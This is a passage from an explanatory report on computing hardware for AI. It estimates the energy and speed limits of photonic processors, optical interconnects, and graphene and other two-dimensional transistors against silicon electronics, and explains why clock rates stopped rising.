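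At 1,550 nanometres, a common wavelength in optical fibre, each photon carries 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the result takes about 8.4 femtojoules of light (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Each extra bit doubles the number of levels and quadruples the light needed.

| Precision of the result | Photons | Light energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 0.03 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 8.4 |
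| 10 bits | 1.05 million | 134 |
| 16 bits | 4.3 billion | 550,000 |

All the multiplications in a sum share these 65,536 photons. A sum of 64 products needs about 1,000 photons per product, and a sum of 10,000 needs six or seven. Above 65,536 products, each needs less than one photon on average, which still works because the detector only has to measure the total.

At 8 bits, then, the energy for light is negligible next to the 20.4 picojoules for electronics. Analogue parts limit precision because they drift with temperature, disturb their neighbours and differ slightly from their design. McMahon considers more than 10 bits difficult for any analogue computer. Each additional bit also roughly doubles the converters' energy use.

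Neural networks can work with less precision. Anderson and colleagues tested this with the screen of a Google Pixel phone as the input, a liquid-crystal panel as the weights and a camera as the detector. The apparatus was too slow to run a whole language model, so they ran about 10,000 sums from different parts of a small Transformer. They then added the errors they measured to a simulation of the full model, which predicted text nearly as well as the digital version. In a separate simulation, cutting the inputs to 5 bits and the outputs to 7 raised the model's prediction error only from 3.006 to 3.007. With 5-bit outputs, it rose to 3.40.

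### Why the energy advantage should grow with model size

The width of a Transformer, d, is the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. A typical matrix in the model has about d² weights. An electronic processor spends about the same energy on every multiplication, so its energy per matrix grows with d². An optical processor with fixed weights pays for d inputs, d outputs and a constant amount of light for each output, so its energy grows only with d. With the component figures above:

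electronic energy / optical energy ≈ 0.3d² / 20.4d = d/68

A model twice as wide should therefore have twice the energy advantage.

This depends on each multiplication needing less light as models get wider. Anderson and colleagues simulated models with widths (d) from 192 to 1,536 to find how much light each needed to match the accuracy of an 8-bit digital version. The narrowest needed about 1,500 photons per multiplication, and the number fell nearly in proportion to 1/d. If it had stayed constant, the light would eventually have used more energy than anything else, and optical energy would have grown with d² too.

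For Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion weights and a width of 20,480, they estimated that optics would use about 140 times less energy than an A100. The simple ratio gives 300, but the full estimate is lower, partly because in attention both numbers in each product come from the text and need converting. For an imaginary model with 4 quadrillion weights, they estimated a factor of 8,500.

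Nobody has built the machine these estimates describe. To reach the hundredfold advantage, it would have to multiply a list of numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. Digital AI chips are also improving. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold gain in their efficiency about every seven years, but argue that optics would keep much of its lead even if it took ten years to develop.

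Saving energy could let an operator with a fixed electricity supply serve more users, which raises throughput. It would raise serial speed, making each answer arrive sooner, only if the lower heat allowed faster clocks or shorter distances between chips.

### The lack of an optical memory

Light is hard to store. Holding a signal for one microsecond takes 200 metres of optical fibre. Photonic processors therefore keep their weights as physical settings, such as the temperature of a heater, and load new settings from electronic memory when the weights don't all fit at once.

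Suppose a device holds a 256-by-256 grid, or 65,536 weights, and can load a new grid every 10 nanoseconds. For a model with 70 billion weights:

70 billion / 65,536 ≈ 1.07 million loads per token

1.07 million × 10 nanoseconds ≈ 10.7 milliseconds per token

One device would produce about 93 tokens a second, however quickly light crossed the grid. The assumed loading time is also optimistic. The liquid-crystal panel in the Aalto prototype takes 17 milliseconds to refresh, and at that speed one token would take five hours.

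At one byte per weight, loading a grid every 10 nanoseconds requires reading 6.6 terabytes a second, twice what an H100 can read from its memory. With the H100's memory, the device would slow to 47 tokens a second, because the optics would be idle while the weights loaded, as the H100's arithmetic circuits are.

Loading weights also eliminates the energy advantage when the device serves a single user. Converting a weight to a voltage takes 10 picojoules even at 5 bits, and the device then uses that weight only once. An electronic processor could do the multiplication with 0.3 picojoules. At least 33 users would have to share each load before the optics could match the electronic processor's energy use.

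A hundred devices, each loading a different part of every layer, would cut the loading time to 0.107 milliseconds, enough for 9,300 tokens a second. Together they would need 100 times the memory bandwidth, and they would have to exchange results. With 320 exchanges per token at 1 microsecond each, the speed would fall to about 2,300 tokens a second.

With 1.07 million devices, every weight could have a permanent place, so none would need loading, but the hardware would take up a lot of space. McMahon gives a density of up to a million photonic components per square centimetre, so 70 billion weights would cover about 7 square metres at one component each. Taalas's electronic HC1, which also has its weights built in, holds about a billion weights per square centimetre. McMahon suggests a denser photonic option, patterned surfaces that light shines through, and expects that 100 square centimetres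 could hold over a billion fixed weights. Seventy such surfaces could hold the model, but a new model would require new surfaces.

Fixed weights don't solve the problem for the KV cache, which differs for every text and grows with every token. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of photonic hardware for language models, concludes that photonic systems could beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in throughput and energy efficiency, but that this requires breakthroughs in memory, especially for long texts and very large stores of data. Lightmatter also sees no clear practical way to build a scalable new memory.

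### Nonlinear steps and optical transistors

Between matrix multiplications, a Transformer performs several operations that lenses and interferometers can't. *What is next for LLMs?* describes the main ones. Softmax turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Layer normalization subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their spread. The function f, which acts on each number separately, is the easiest of the three to imitate with light.

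Most designs leave these steps to electronics, so signals must leave the optics and return several times per layer. Anderson and colleagues found that the digital steps account for little of the computation or energy. They may also add little time. If an 80-layer model makes four such trips per layer and each takes 3 nanoseconds, the time of a full cycle on Lightelligence's PACE, the 320 trips add about a microsecond per token. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast takes over 1,300 microseconds per token. Real layers are much wider than PACE and would need many devices, but these figures suggest that memory limits speed far more than the nonlinear steps do.

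An optical transistor, in which one beam switches another, could keep everything in light. Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, sets out six conditions that such a device must meet before anyone can build a large computer from it:

- Its output must have the right wavelength and shape to drive the next device.
- It must be able to drive at least two others.
- It must clean up the signal, so that small errors don't build up from stage to stage.
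- Light reflected back into its output must not act as an input.
- It must work without very precise adjustment of each device.
- A 1 must still count as a 1 after the beam has lost some of its power.

Electronic transistors meet all of these. Miller, a physicist at Stanford University who helped invent some of the early optical switches, wrote that apparently only one optical device had ever met them well enough for large systems. That device combined light detectors with modulators, and researchers at Bell Labs used it in an experimental system with over 60,000 light beams.

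A device that meets the conditions must also use very little energy. McMahon puts the switching energy of a modern transistor below 10 attojoules, the energy of about 78 photons at 1,550 nanometres. Some optical switches are faster than transistors. McMahon cites one that handled pulses of 46 femtoseconds, while a transistor takes about 20 times as long, roughly a picosecond. But Stanford University's *Optical logic?*, a page on Miller's research, explains that electronic chips already run far below the speed of their transistors, mainly because a large chip would melt if all its logic switched that fast. An optical chip that used more energy per step would have to run even slower.

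*An optical transistor of the nonlinear resonant structure* (2026) still calls it a significant challenge to build a practical optical device that matches an electronic transistor. It proposes a new design and notes that some earlier proposals needed around a million watts of light to operate.

### Component size and loss

A state-of-the-art electronic chip has about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, 10,000 times the density of photonic components. This somewhat overstates the advantage of electronics, because one multiplication takes thousands of transistors and a modern processor can switch only about 3% of its transistors in a clock cycle without overheating.

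Counting multiplications gives a fairer comparison. McMahon calculates that an H100 can do about 4 million 8-bit multiplications per nanosecond. A 64-by-64 optical grid that takes in a new list every nanosecond does 4,096 multiplications in that time, and a 256-by-256 grid does 65,536. McMahon estimates that a grid would need to be about 1,000 by 1,000 to match the parallelism of an electronic chip, and 10,000 by 10,000 for a substantial advantage.

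Bigger grids lose more light because it passes through more components and the losses multiply. Commercial factories can make waveguides that lose only about 1.4% of the light per centimetre, but more escapes where light enters and leaves each component. In an interferometer mesh for N beams, each beam passes through about N interferometers, and a general matrix needs two meshes. If each interferometer loses 2% of the light, a 64-beam system sends light through 128 in a row and 7.5% of it survives. With 256 beams, the light passes through 512 and only 0.003% survives, so each beam would have to be more than 2,000 times brighter at the start than in the 64-beam system to give an equally precise result.

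Designs in which each beam meets only one weight avoid this long chain. McMahon considers a free-space processor with a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix the most likely near-term route to a large advantage. If it completed one matrix-vector product per nanosecond, it would do 25 times as many multiplications per second as the H100. McMahon's group has built a free-space prototype that does over 500,000 multiplications in one pass of light, but slow input and output keep its performance many orders of magnitude below that of an electronic processor.

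### What Ceres has to measure

In December 2026 the Californian company Ceres, formerly Opticore, announced a 256-by-256 photonic processor and $65 million in funding. Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m to deliver first CMOS-manufacturable silicon photonic* reports the company's claims that the processor is the largest of its kind and up to 100 times as energy-efficient as electronic processors. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't name the processor used for comparison.

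Ceres's chip uses modulators to put both the inputs and the weights onto light and send them across an array of detectors. It doesn't need a separate stored setting for every weight, so the calculation for a 65,536-weight grid doesn't apply to it. Each product is the difference between the readings of two detectors, much as in DUET. The chip can add up many products before converting the total into a digital number, so it needs fewer conversions.

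Ceres's website gives an efficiency of 250 trillion operations per second per watt. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, the pair uses 8 femtojoules. If 256 values enter along the rows and 256 along the columns, as the description suggests, each step turns 512 new values into 65,536 products. Reading and converting one value could then use at most about 1 picojoule, a twelfth of Anderson and colleagues' figure. Ceres may have much better converters, or its efficiency figure may exclude some of the electronics.

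Even if the figure includes every part of the chip, the saving for a whole system depends on how people use it. Take Llama 3.1 8B, which needs 16 billion operations per token and has 16 gigabytes of weights. Anderson and colleagues assume 1 picojoule per bit for reading separate memory chips, and an H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. This gives a rough energy budget per token:

| | One user | 300 users sharing each read |
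|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 128 millijoules | 0.43 millijoules |
| Arithmetic on an H100 | 11 millijoules | 11 millijoules |
| Arithmetic at Ceres's figure | 0.06 millijoules | 0.06 millijoules |
| Saving in the total | 8% | 96% |

Nearly perfect arithmetic hardly matters for one user, but for 300 it could cut the energy by a factor of more than 20, as long as the chip is precise enough and the rest of the server uses little. That would greatly increase throughput per watt, but it wouldn't necessarily give any of the 300 an answer sooner. A single user might also leave most of the chip idle, because if every row sends the same weights to all 256 columns, one user's list of numbers can occupy only one column.

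A convincing test would therefore specify the model and the number of users, measure the whole machine's power use, and report the energy per token at a stated response time and output quality, as GeekRadar recommends. To address the speed gap, it would also need to report the tokens per second for one user. Ceres plans to show a language model running on its chip in March 2027. According to GeekRadar, partners are due to evaluate the hardware in early 2028, and the company hopes to start volume production later that year.

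### Optical links

Miller argued in 2010 that light could compete with copper wires much more easily than with transistors. An electrical link has to charge the whole wire to the signal voltage, so a longer wire takes more energy. An optical link only has to deliver enough light to charge the detector at the far end. At 10 gigahertz, a wire's signal loss per metre is also about 10,000 times that of an optical connection, according to McMahon.

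Light already carries data over long distances and between machines in data centres. In the usual arrangement, the optical parts sit in a plug at the edge of a circuit board. The data first have to travel from the chip to the plug through copper, which weakens and blurs the signal, so extra electronics clean it up. Co-packaged optics moves the optical parts into the same package as the chip:

1. The chip sends its bits as electrical pulses over a few millimetres of wire.
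2. Modulators copy the pulses onto laser light, often with a different colour for each stream of bits.
3. The colours travel together through an optical fibre to another chip.
4. Detectors beside that chip turn the light back into electrical pulses.

Both chips still do all their arithmetic electronically, and each bit only has to arrive as a recognisable 0 or 1, so the problems with analogue precision and optical memory don't arise.

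Lightmatter now concentrates on this business. When it announced its own photonic processor in 2025, it said that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and presented the processor as research for the future. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, from August 2026, lists the company's link technology, Passage, as an early product and describes the company's recent products as overwhelmingly for connections. The Passage M1000, announced in 2025, is a photonic layer that sits underneath the electronic chips. Its total bandwidth is 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) a second, over four times the rate at which an H100 reads its own memory.

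Carson (2025), who works for the company Lightmatter, writes in *Charting the Photonic Future of AI Interconnect* that links between processors have not kept up with the processors themselves, which often have to wait for data. A leading platform joins 72 processor packages electrically, and Carson expects training advanced models to require ever larger groups.

### More bandwidth and faster answers

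Higher bandwidth speeds up an exchange between chips only if transmitting the data takes a significant share of the time. In Llama 3 70B, one user's token passes between layers as a list of 8,192 numbers, which takes up 16 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number. The table adds the time to transmit this data to a fixed delay of 1 microsecond per message, which is Erdil's assumption. It compares a link of 400 gigabits a second with a hypothetical link that has the M1000's entire bandwidth.

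| Link | One user | 300 users |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 1.3 microseconds | 99 microseconds |
| 114 terabits a second | 1.0 microsecond | 1.3 microseconds |

With 285 times the bandwidth, the exchange is about 75 times faster for a batch of 300 users but only 1.3 times faster for a single user. More bandwidth therefore helps most with training, reading long prompts and serving many people at once.

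*China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gain at Peking University, where researchers linked electronic chips with optical transceivers running at 400 gigabits a second. The system ran AI models over 100 times faster with a ninth of the usual computing resources. The chips were FPGAs, whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, and the researchers combined the links with specific algorithms. By Amdahl's law, faster links alone could make a system 100 times faster only if communication had taken up at least 99% of its running time. So either the earlier system spent almost all its time moving data, or the algorithms produced much of the gain. A well-designed group of GPUs would gain far less from faster links.

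Optical links could still raise serial speed by reducing the number of hops a message takes between chips. In Erdil's model, 100 GPUs running Llama 3 70B reach only 160 tokens a second, because each exchange of data takes 18 hops around a ring. If every GPU could reach all the others directly, an exchange would take two hops, one to collect the partial sums and one to share the totals. This would cut the exchange time per token from 5.8 milliseconds to 0.64 and raise the speed to about 940 tokens a second.

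Electrical switches already provide direct connections within a rack, but signals fade too quickly in copper to connect much larger groups at the same data rate. Light can extend these connections across many racks, though the greater distance adds some delay.

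## Graphene transistors and switches driven by light

Graphene might improve the transistor, which photonic processors leave unchanged. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004 by peeling it off graphite with adhesive tape, and engineers soon hoped it would replace silicon. Twenty-two years later, processors still use silicon, and the fastest run at 5 to 6 GHz.

### Why electrons move fast in graphene

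The carbon atoms in graphene form a honeycomb, with each atom 0.142 nanometres from its three neighbours. As the review *Neuromorphic Floating-Gate Memory Based on 2D Materials* explains, three of each atom's four outer electrons form strong bonds within the sheet. The fourth occupies an orbital that extends above and below the sheet and overlaps with neighbouring orbitals, so it can move from atom to atom. These mobile electrons carry the current.

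In most materials, a moving electron's energy E rises with the square of its momentum p:

E = p²/2m

Here m is the electron's effective mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate. In graphene, the honeycomb pattern makes the energy rise in direct proportion to the momentum:

E = v|p|

An electron's speed is the rate at which its energy changes with momentum, so in graphene it is always v, whatever the electron's energy. *Subcycle videography of lightwave-driven Landau-Zener-Majorana transitions in graphene* (Eggers, Inzani and colleagues, 2026) puts v at 1.07 million metres per second, about 1/280 of the speed of light.

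Electrons keep that speed and direction only between collisions. Their average speed along a channel, called the drift speed, is lower. Mobility is the drift speed divided by the strength of the electric field that pushes the electrons. The review *Two-Dimensional Materials, the Ultimate Solution for Future Electronics and Very-Large-Scale Integrated Circuits* gives graphene a mobility of over 10,000 cm²/Vs at room temperature, and up to 100,000 for a suspended sheet. Silicon's is about 550, according to a comparison in Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2024), *Ultrahigh-mobility semiconducting epitaxial graphene on silicon carbide*.

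These figures exaggerate how much graphene would speed up a modern transistor, because mobility predicts electrons' speed only in weak fields. A voltage of 0.7 volts across a 20-nanometre channel makes a field of 350,000 volts per centimetre. Multiplying that field by silicon's mobility gives a speed of 1.9 million metres per second, but electrons in silicon level off at roughly 100,000 metres per second because they lose energy to vibrations of the crystal. Graphene's electrons can't exceed 1.07 million metres per second. Graphene could therefore shorten the time electrons take to cross a channel by a factor of about ten at most, even where its mobility is 20 or 200 times higher than silicon's.

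### The missing band gap

Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor such as silicon, one band is almost full, the next is almost empty, and a band gap separates them. A full band carries no current because its electrons move equally in opposite directions, and it has no vacancies that would let the balance shift. Silicon conducts only when the upper band has some electrons or the lower one has some vacancies. A transistor's gate voltage supplies them, and without it the transistor is off.

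In graphene the two bands touch, so there is no gap. The gate can still vary the current, which is lowest when the voltage puts the electrons at the point where the bands meet. But heat and stray charges always leave some electrons free to move, so the current in the on state is typically only about ten times that in the off state. Chemistry World's *Semiconducting graphene allows transistor creation in step toward silicon chip integration* describes the result as a transistor that conducts extremely well when on but is impossible to turn off.

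Suppose a chip has 10 billion transistors, each carrying 10 microamperes when on, with a supply of 0.8 volts. If every transistor is off but still passes a tenth of that current, the chip leaks 10,000 amperes and gives off 8 kilowatts. With an on-off ratio of 10,000 instead of 10, it would give off 8 watts, and with a ratio of a million, 0.08 watts.

The size of the gap sets how far the current can fall. An electron needs energy to get over the barrier that the gate creates, and at room temperature each extra 0.06 electronvolts (eV) of barrier stops nine out of ten of the electrons that would otherwise cross. The barrier can be about half as high as the band gap before charge starts to flow in the lower band instead. This gives a rough rule for how much the gap adds to the on-off ratio:

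on-off ratio ≈ 10^(half the gap / 0.06 eV)

Cutting graphene into narrow ribbons opens a band gap, but Scientific American's *Graphene Finally Gets an Electronic On/Off Switch* reported in 2015 that ribbons and other odd shapes had reached only 0.1 eV. By this rule, a 0.1 eV gap gives an on/off ratio of less than ten. A 0.5 eV gap gives about 15,000, which agrees with the review of two-dimensional materials, where 0.5 eV is the minimum gap for logic circuits to reach ratios of 10,000 or more.

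### Cut-off frequency and clock rate

The speeds that researchers report for graphene transistors are usually cut-off frequencies. A transistor amplifies because a small current into the gate controls a larger current through the channel. At higher frequencies, the gate has to take in and give up its charge more often, so it needs more current to produce the same effect. The cut-off frequency is the point at which the current going in is as large as the current coming out. If charge takes a time τ to cross a channel of length L at speed v, then the cut-off frequency is at most about

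f = 1/(2πτ) = v/(2πL)

For silicon, with v at 100,000 metres per second and a 30-nanometre channel, this gives 530 GHz. In 2007 IBM measured a cut-off frequency of 485 GHz on a transistor from its 45-nanometre silicon technology. Three years later, IBM's z196 mainframe processor, which used the same generation of technology, ran at 5.2 GHz, less than one-ninetieth of that frequency.

Most of this difference comes from the work a transistor has to do in a logic circuit. At its cut-off frequency a transistor no longer amplifies, so it can at best just drive one other transistor like itself. In a processor it has to drive several others, charge the connecting wires, and swing the voltage fully between 0 and 1. Suppose this takes 10 picoseconds per logic gate. If one clock step includes 16 gates in a row, plus 30 picoseconds to store the result and allow for uneven timing, it lasts 190 picoseconds,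 and the clock runs at about 5.3 GHz. Doubling the cut-off frequency would shorten only the part of each 10 picoseconds that depends on the transistor.

### Graphene transistors for radio

*Epitaxial graphene transistors on SiC substrates* (2008) suggested that graphene might make excellent radio-frequency devices even if nobody could open a large enough band gap in it, because these devices tolerate large leakage currents. A radio amplifier, for example, never has to switch off completely. IBM pursued the idea with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the programme produced *Wafer-scale Epitaxial Graphene Growth on the Si-face of Hexagonal SiC (0001)* (2010).

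In February 2010 IBM reported a graphene transistor with a cut-off frequency of 100 GHz. Its gate was 240 nanometres long, and a silicon transistor with a gate of that length reached about 40 GHz. Later that year, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported 300 GHz, and in 2012 it reported 427 GHz for a channel under 100 nanometres long. Electrons crossing a 100-nanometre channel at graphene's full 1.07 million metres per second would give a cut-off frequency of 1,700 GHz, so the 2012 device reached no more than a quarter of the ideal. It also fell short of the 485 GHz that IBM had reached in 2007 with a silicon transistor, although the silicon transistor had a shorter channel.

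The records are for intrinsic cut-off frequency, which researchers calculate by subtracting the effects of the test pads and wiring, although such effects remain in a working circuit. These transistors also stopped amplifying power at much lower frequencies, often a few tens of gigahertz, partly because the current through a channel without a band gap varies with the output voltage. *Epitaxial Graphenes on Silicon Carbide* (2010) reported that manufacturers could already make high-frequency transistors across a whole wafer, but that logic devices still needed much more work on the material.

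IT之家's *刷新全球纪录！我国科研人员成功研制新型高频晶体管* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a transistor from the Institute of Metal Research in Shenyang, announced in June 2026. A single sheet of graphene lies between silicon and germanium, and current flows through the sheet instead of along it, so the charge has only one layer of atoms to cross. An energy barrier forms on each side, where the graphene meets the semiconductor. Graphene has few places for electrons near the point where its bands touch, so a little extra charge noticeably shifts its energy level and changes the height of the barriers. The barriers are unequal, so the current changes far more on the germanium side than on the silicon side, which produces a current gain of 18 million, the highest yet for any transistor. Because the barriers can block the current, the graphene doesn't need a band gap.

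The measured intrinsic cut-off frequency was 132 GHz. This is a record for vertical transistors with a two-dimensional layer in the middle, but only about a quarter of what IBM measured in silicon in 2007. The team also simulated a version with better doping, lower contact resistance and less stray capacitance, which exceeded 1,000 GHz (1 terahertz). The intended uses are 6G radio, sensors and fast signal processing. Nobody has built a processor from such transistors, and a terahertz cut-off frequency would not give the processor a terahertz clock speed.

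### Semiconducting graphene on silicon carbide

A form of graphene with a usable gap grows on silicon carbide. At high temperature, silicon evaporates from the crystal's surface and the remaining carbon forms graphene. The first layer, called the buffer layer, stays partly attached to the crystal. Paidi, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Site-Specific Orbital Symmetry Breaking in Epitaxial Graphene on Silicon Carbide*, examined this layer with an electron microscope and compared the results with simulations. About a quarter of its carbon atoms bond to silicon atoms underneath. Each of these bonds uses up an electron that would otherwise travel through the sheet and distorts the carbon bonds nearby. This disrupts the regular pattern that makes graphene's bands touch, which opens a gap.

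Edward Conrad's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported a gap of over 0.5 eV in this layer in 2015. According to Scientific American, the gap disappeared when the group grew the layer just 20 °C cooler. Earlier samples of the layer also conducted badly, with a mobility of only 1 according to Zhao and colleagues, because their bonds to the crystal were disordered.

Zhao and colleagues, at Tianjin University and Georgia Tech, found a way to grow an orderly layer:

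1. They stack two small silicon carbide chips in a graphite container, with the carbon side of one facing the silicon side of the other across a gap of micrometres.
2. They clean the surfaces at 900 °C in a vacuum, then heat the chips to 1,300 °C in argon, which produces a regular staircase of tiny steps.
3. They hold the chips at about 1,600 °C for one to two hours. The narrow gap traps silicon vapour, so the surface changes slowly and stays close to equilibrium. The steps merge into wide, flat terraces, and the buffer layer covers them.

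The layer covered about 80% of a 3.5 by 4.5 millimetre chip and had a band gap of 0.6 eV. To measure the mobility, the team coated strips of the material with oxygen, which pulls electrons out of the sheet and leaves vacancies that carry current. The best strip reached 5,500 cm²/Vs, ten times silicon's mobility.

The team's transistor had a mobility of 22, which is 250 times lower than in the best strip and 25 times lower than in silicon. A transistor needs an insulating layer between the gate and the channel, and the team's layer scattered the charge moving underneath it. Barriers at the metal contacts reduced performance further. The on-off ratio was 10,000. Zhao and colleagues predict a million, but they assume an ideal insulator and a mobility of 4,000. Conrad told reporters in 2015 that colleagues at Georgia Tech were already getting ratios of about a million, so it is a little surprising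 that the number appears only as a prediction in the 2024 paper.

In Physics World's *Graphene-based semiconductor has a useful bandgap and high electron mobility*, Walter de Heer, who led the work with Lei Ma, compares silicon to a gravel road and the new material to a freeway. The comparison fits the oxygen-coated strips, but so far the transistor is slower than silicon.

Later research has examined what limits transistors made from graphene grown on silicon carbide. *High-quality hexagonal boron nitride selectively grown on patterned epigraphene by MOVPE* (2024) describes a method for growing a flat, clean insulator on this kind of graphene. In *Vibrational properties of epitaxial graphene buffer layer on silicon carbide*, Radtke and Lazzeri (2025) calculated how the buffer layer vibrates. They did not settle how well the layer conducts heat or transfers it to the crystal below, which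 matters for any chip that runs hot. Paidi and colleagues still call the incomplete understanding of the layer's structure a fundamental obstacle to industrial use. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a fellowship project called EpigraFET that plans to improve the transistors and then build a more advanced type, but the entry gives no results yet.

Manufacturing is another problem. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, so nobody can grow this layer at 1,600 °C on an ordinary silicon wafer. Manufacturers would have to use silicon carbide wafers or transfer the layer afterwards, but the layer's band gap depends on its bonds to the silicon carbide. The largest areas without a step measured about 0.5 by 0.3 millimetres, which is enough for many transistors but far smaller than a processor. A 2024 paper, *Analysis of Local Properties and Performance of Bilayer Epitaxial Graphene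 Field Effect*, describes 458 transistors made from ordinary graphene on a chip 15 millimetres square, compared with 336 billion transistors in NVIDIA's Rubin.

### Computers made from other two-dimensional materials

Some other sheet materials a few atoms thick have a natural band gap. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide has one of about 1.8 eV, according to the review *Two-Dimensional Semiconductors for State-of-the-Art Complementary Field-Effect Transistors and Integrated Circuits*. Their mobility is much lower than graphene's, and Zhao and colleagues put the limit at around 300 cm²/Vs, below silicon's. But because the channel is so thin, the gate controls its full thickness and can still shut off the current when the channel is very short.

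Two groups built working computers from these materials in 2025. In April, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described a processor with about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors that runs a standard set of 32-bit instructions. It has a clock rate of 1 kilohertz and works on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes at least 32 steps, or 32 milliseconds. In June, researchers at Pennsylvania State University described a simpler computer that runs at up to 25 kilohertz.

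A 1-kilohertz clock is about twice as fast as the peak firing rate of the fastest human neurons that Wang and colleagues measured, and 5 million times slower than the clock of a fast silicon processor. It is slow mainly because these transistors are enormous by industry standards and deliver weak currents, so each one takes a long time to charge the next. The material matters less. The groups were trying to show that thousands of such transistors could work together, not to reach a high clock rate.

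The Pennsylvania machine uses complementary logic, as silicon chips do. It pairs an n-type transistor, which conducts when the gate voltage is high, with a p-type transistor, which conducts when the voltage is low. One of each pair is always off, so little current flows except during switching. Good p-type sheets are harder to find than n-type ones. Compound Semiconductor's *Scientists turn insulating BN into wafer-scale p-type semiconductor* reports that researchers at the University of Tokyo grew one across a 2-inch wafer in 2026 by adding carbon to boron nitride, which is normally an insulator. Compound Semiconductor's *Korean team turns single 2D crystal into a transistor* describes a way to avoid the difficulty of joining different sheets. The team started with one layered crystal and chemically converted parts of it into the channel, the insulator and the contacts.

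Industry has since made much smaller devices. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that the Belgian research centre imec, the equipment maker ASML and the chipmaker TSMC used standard production equipment to make both types of transistor from two-dimensional materials on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer in June 2026. The transistors have 28-nanometre gates and sit 50 nanometres apart, and 94% of them worked.

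A yield of 94% is impressive for a new material but far too low for a processor. If each transistor has a 94% chance of working, independently of the others, a circuit of 100 transistors has a 0.94^100 chance of working, or about one in 500. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

Between 1990 and 2004, the clock rates of Intel's processors rose about a hundredfold, from 33 MHz to 3.8 GHz. In the two decades since, the clock rates of the fastest desktop processors have less than doubled. Transistors kept getting smaller and faster, but heat and wires limited clock rates.

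A transistor's gate and the wire leading to it store charge, like a small battery. Switching from 0 to 1 fills this store and switching back empties it, and the energy turns into heat. The power a chip uses for switching is

P = aCV²f

where C is the capacitance, the total amount of charge the chip's gates and wires store per volt, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock rate, and a is the share of the transistors that switch in each step.

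Take a chip with 10 billion transistors and a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads for each, most of it from wires, which adds up to 1 microfarad. With V at 0.8 volts, f at 5 GHz and 3% of the transistors switching in each step:

P = 0.03 × 0.000001 × 0.8² × 5,000,000,000 = 96 watts

At 50 GHz, the same chip would use 960 watts. It would probably also need a higher voltage, because transistors switch faster at higher voltages, and power rises with the square of the voltage.

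Until about 2005, shrinking the transistors took care of this. If engineers made every dimension 1.4 times smaller, they could reduce the voltage and the capacitance per transistor by the same factor and raise the clock rate by 1.4. The power per transistor then fell by half:

(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ 1/2

Twice as many transistors fitted into each square centimetre, so the heat per square centimetre stayed the same, while the clock rate rose.

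Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1 and have hardly moved since, because the gate voltage has to switch the transistor from off to on. Each tenfold change in the leakage current takes at least 0.06 volts, so a 100,000-fold change takes at least 0.3 volts, and the transistor needs a few tenths of a volt more to deliver a strong current. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, the power per transistor also stays the same, and the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. Manufacturers therefore kept the clock rate nearly constant and used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel.

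Wires also get slower as they shrink. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the whole wire through the wire's own resistance, which takes about

t = 0.4RC

where R and C are the resistance and capacitance of this one wire. Both are proportional to its length, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to charge. A copper wire 1 millimetre long, 50 nanometres wide and 100 nanometres high has a resistance of about 6,000 ohms and a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads. It takes 480 picoseconds to charge, well over two clock steps at 5 GHz. A signal at two thirds of the speed of light would cover the same millimetre in 5 picoseconds. Halving the wire's width and height makes the resistance four times as high, and the delay grows with it.

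Designers make long wires thicker and divide them with repeaters, which are transistors that restore the signal at intervals, much as the gaps in an axon's myelin do. In a 1-millimetre wire divided into ten equal pieces, the signal takes about 5 picoseconds to cross each piece, or about 50 in total, plus the time the repeaters take to switch. But repeaters take up space and use power.

### What graphene could improve

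Graphene's high mobility could help with heat, because a channel that carries more current at the same voltage could also carry the same current at a lower one. Since power depends on V², halving the voltage of the 96-watt chip to 0.4 volts would allow a clock rate of 20 GHz for the same heat, as long as the transistors could still switch that fast. But every ordinary transistor, including one made of graphene, needs at least 0.06 volts for each tenfold change in current. This limit comes from the temperature, and Zhao and colleagues' prediction has exactly this slope. A ratio of 100,000 between the on and off currents would therefore use 0.3 of the 0.4 volts, leaving only 0.1 volts to produce a strong current.

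The advanced transistors that EpigraFET plans to build might avoid this rule. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier instead of climbing over it, so the current depends less on how many electrons have enough thermal energy. A lower voltage could then switch the transistor just as completely. Researchers have tried this with other materials for years, but they usually struggle to get enough current through the barrier to switch the next transistor quickly.

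A better channel doesn't reduce the capacitance of the wires, which accounts for most of C in the example, so graphene might be more useful as a wire. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) says that a chip the size of a postage stamp contains about 100 kilometres of copper wiring, and that copper conducts worse in very thin wires because the electrons keep hitting the surface. A single sheet of graphene is one atom thick, so it has no rough surface for its electrons to hit, but it also can't carry much current.

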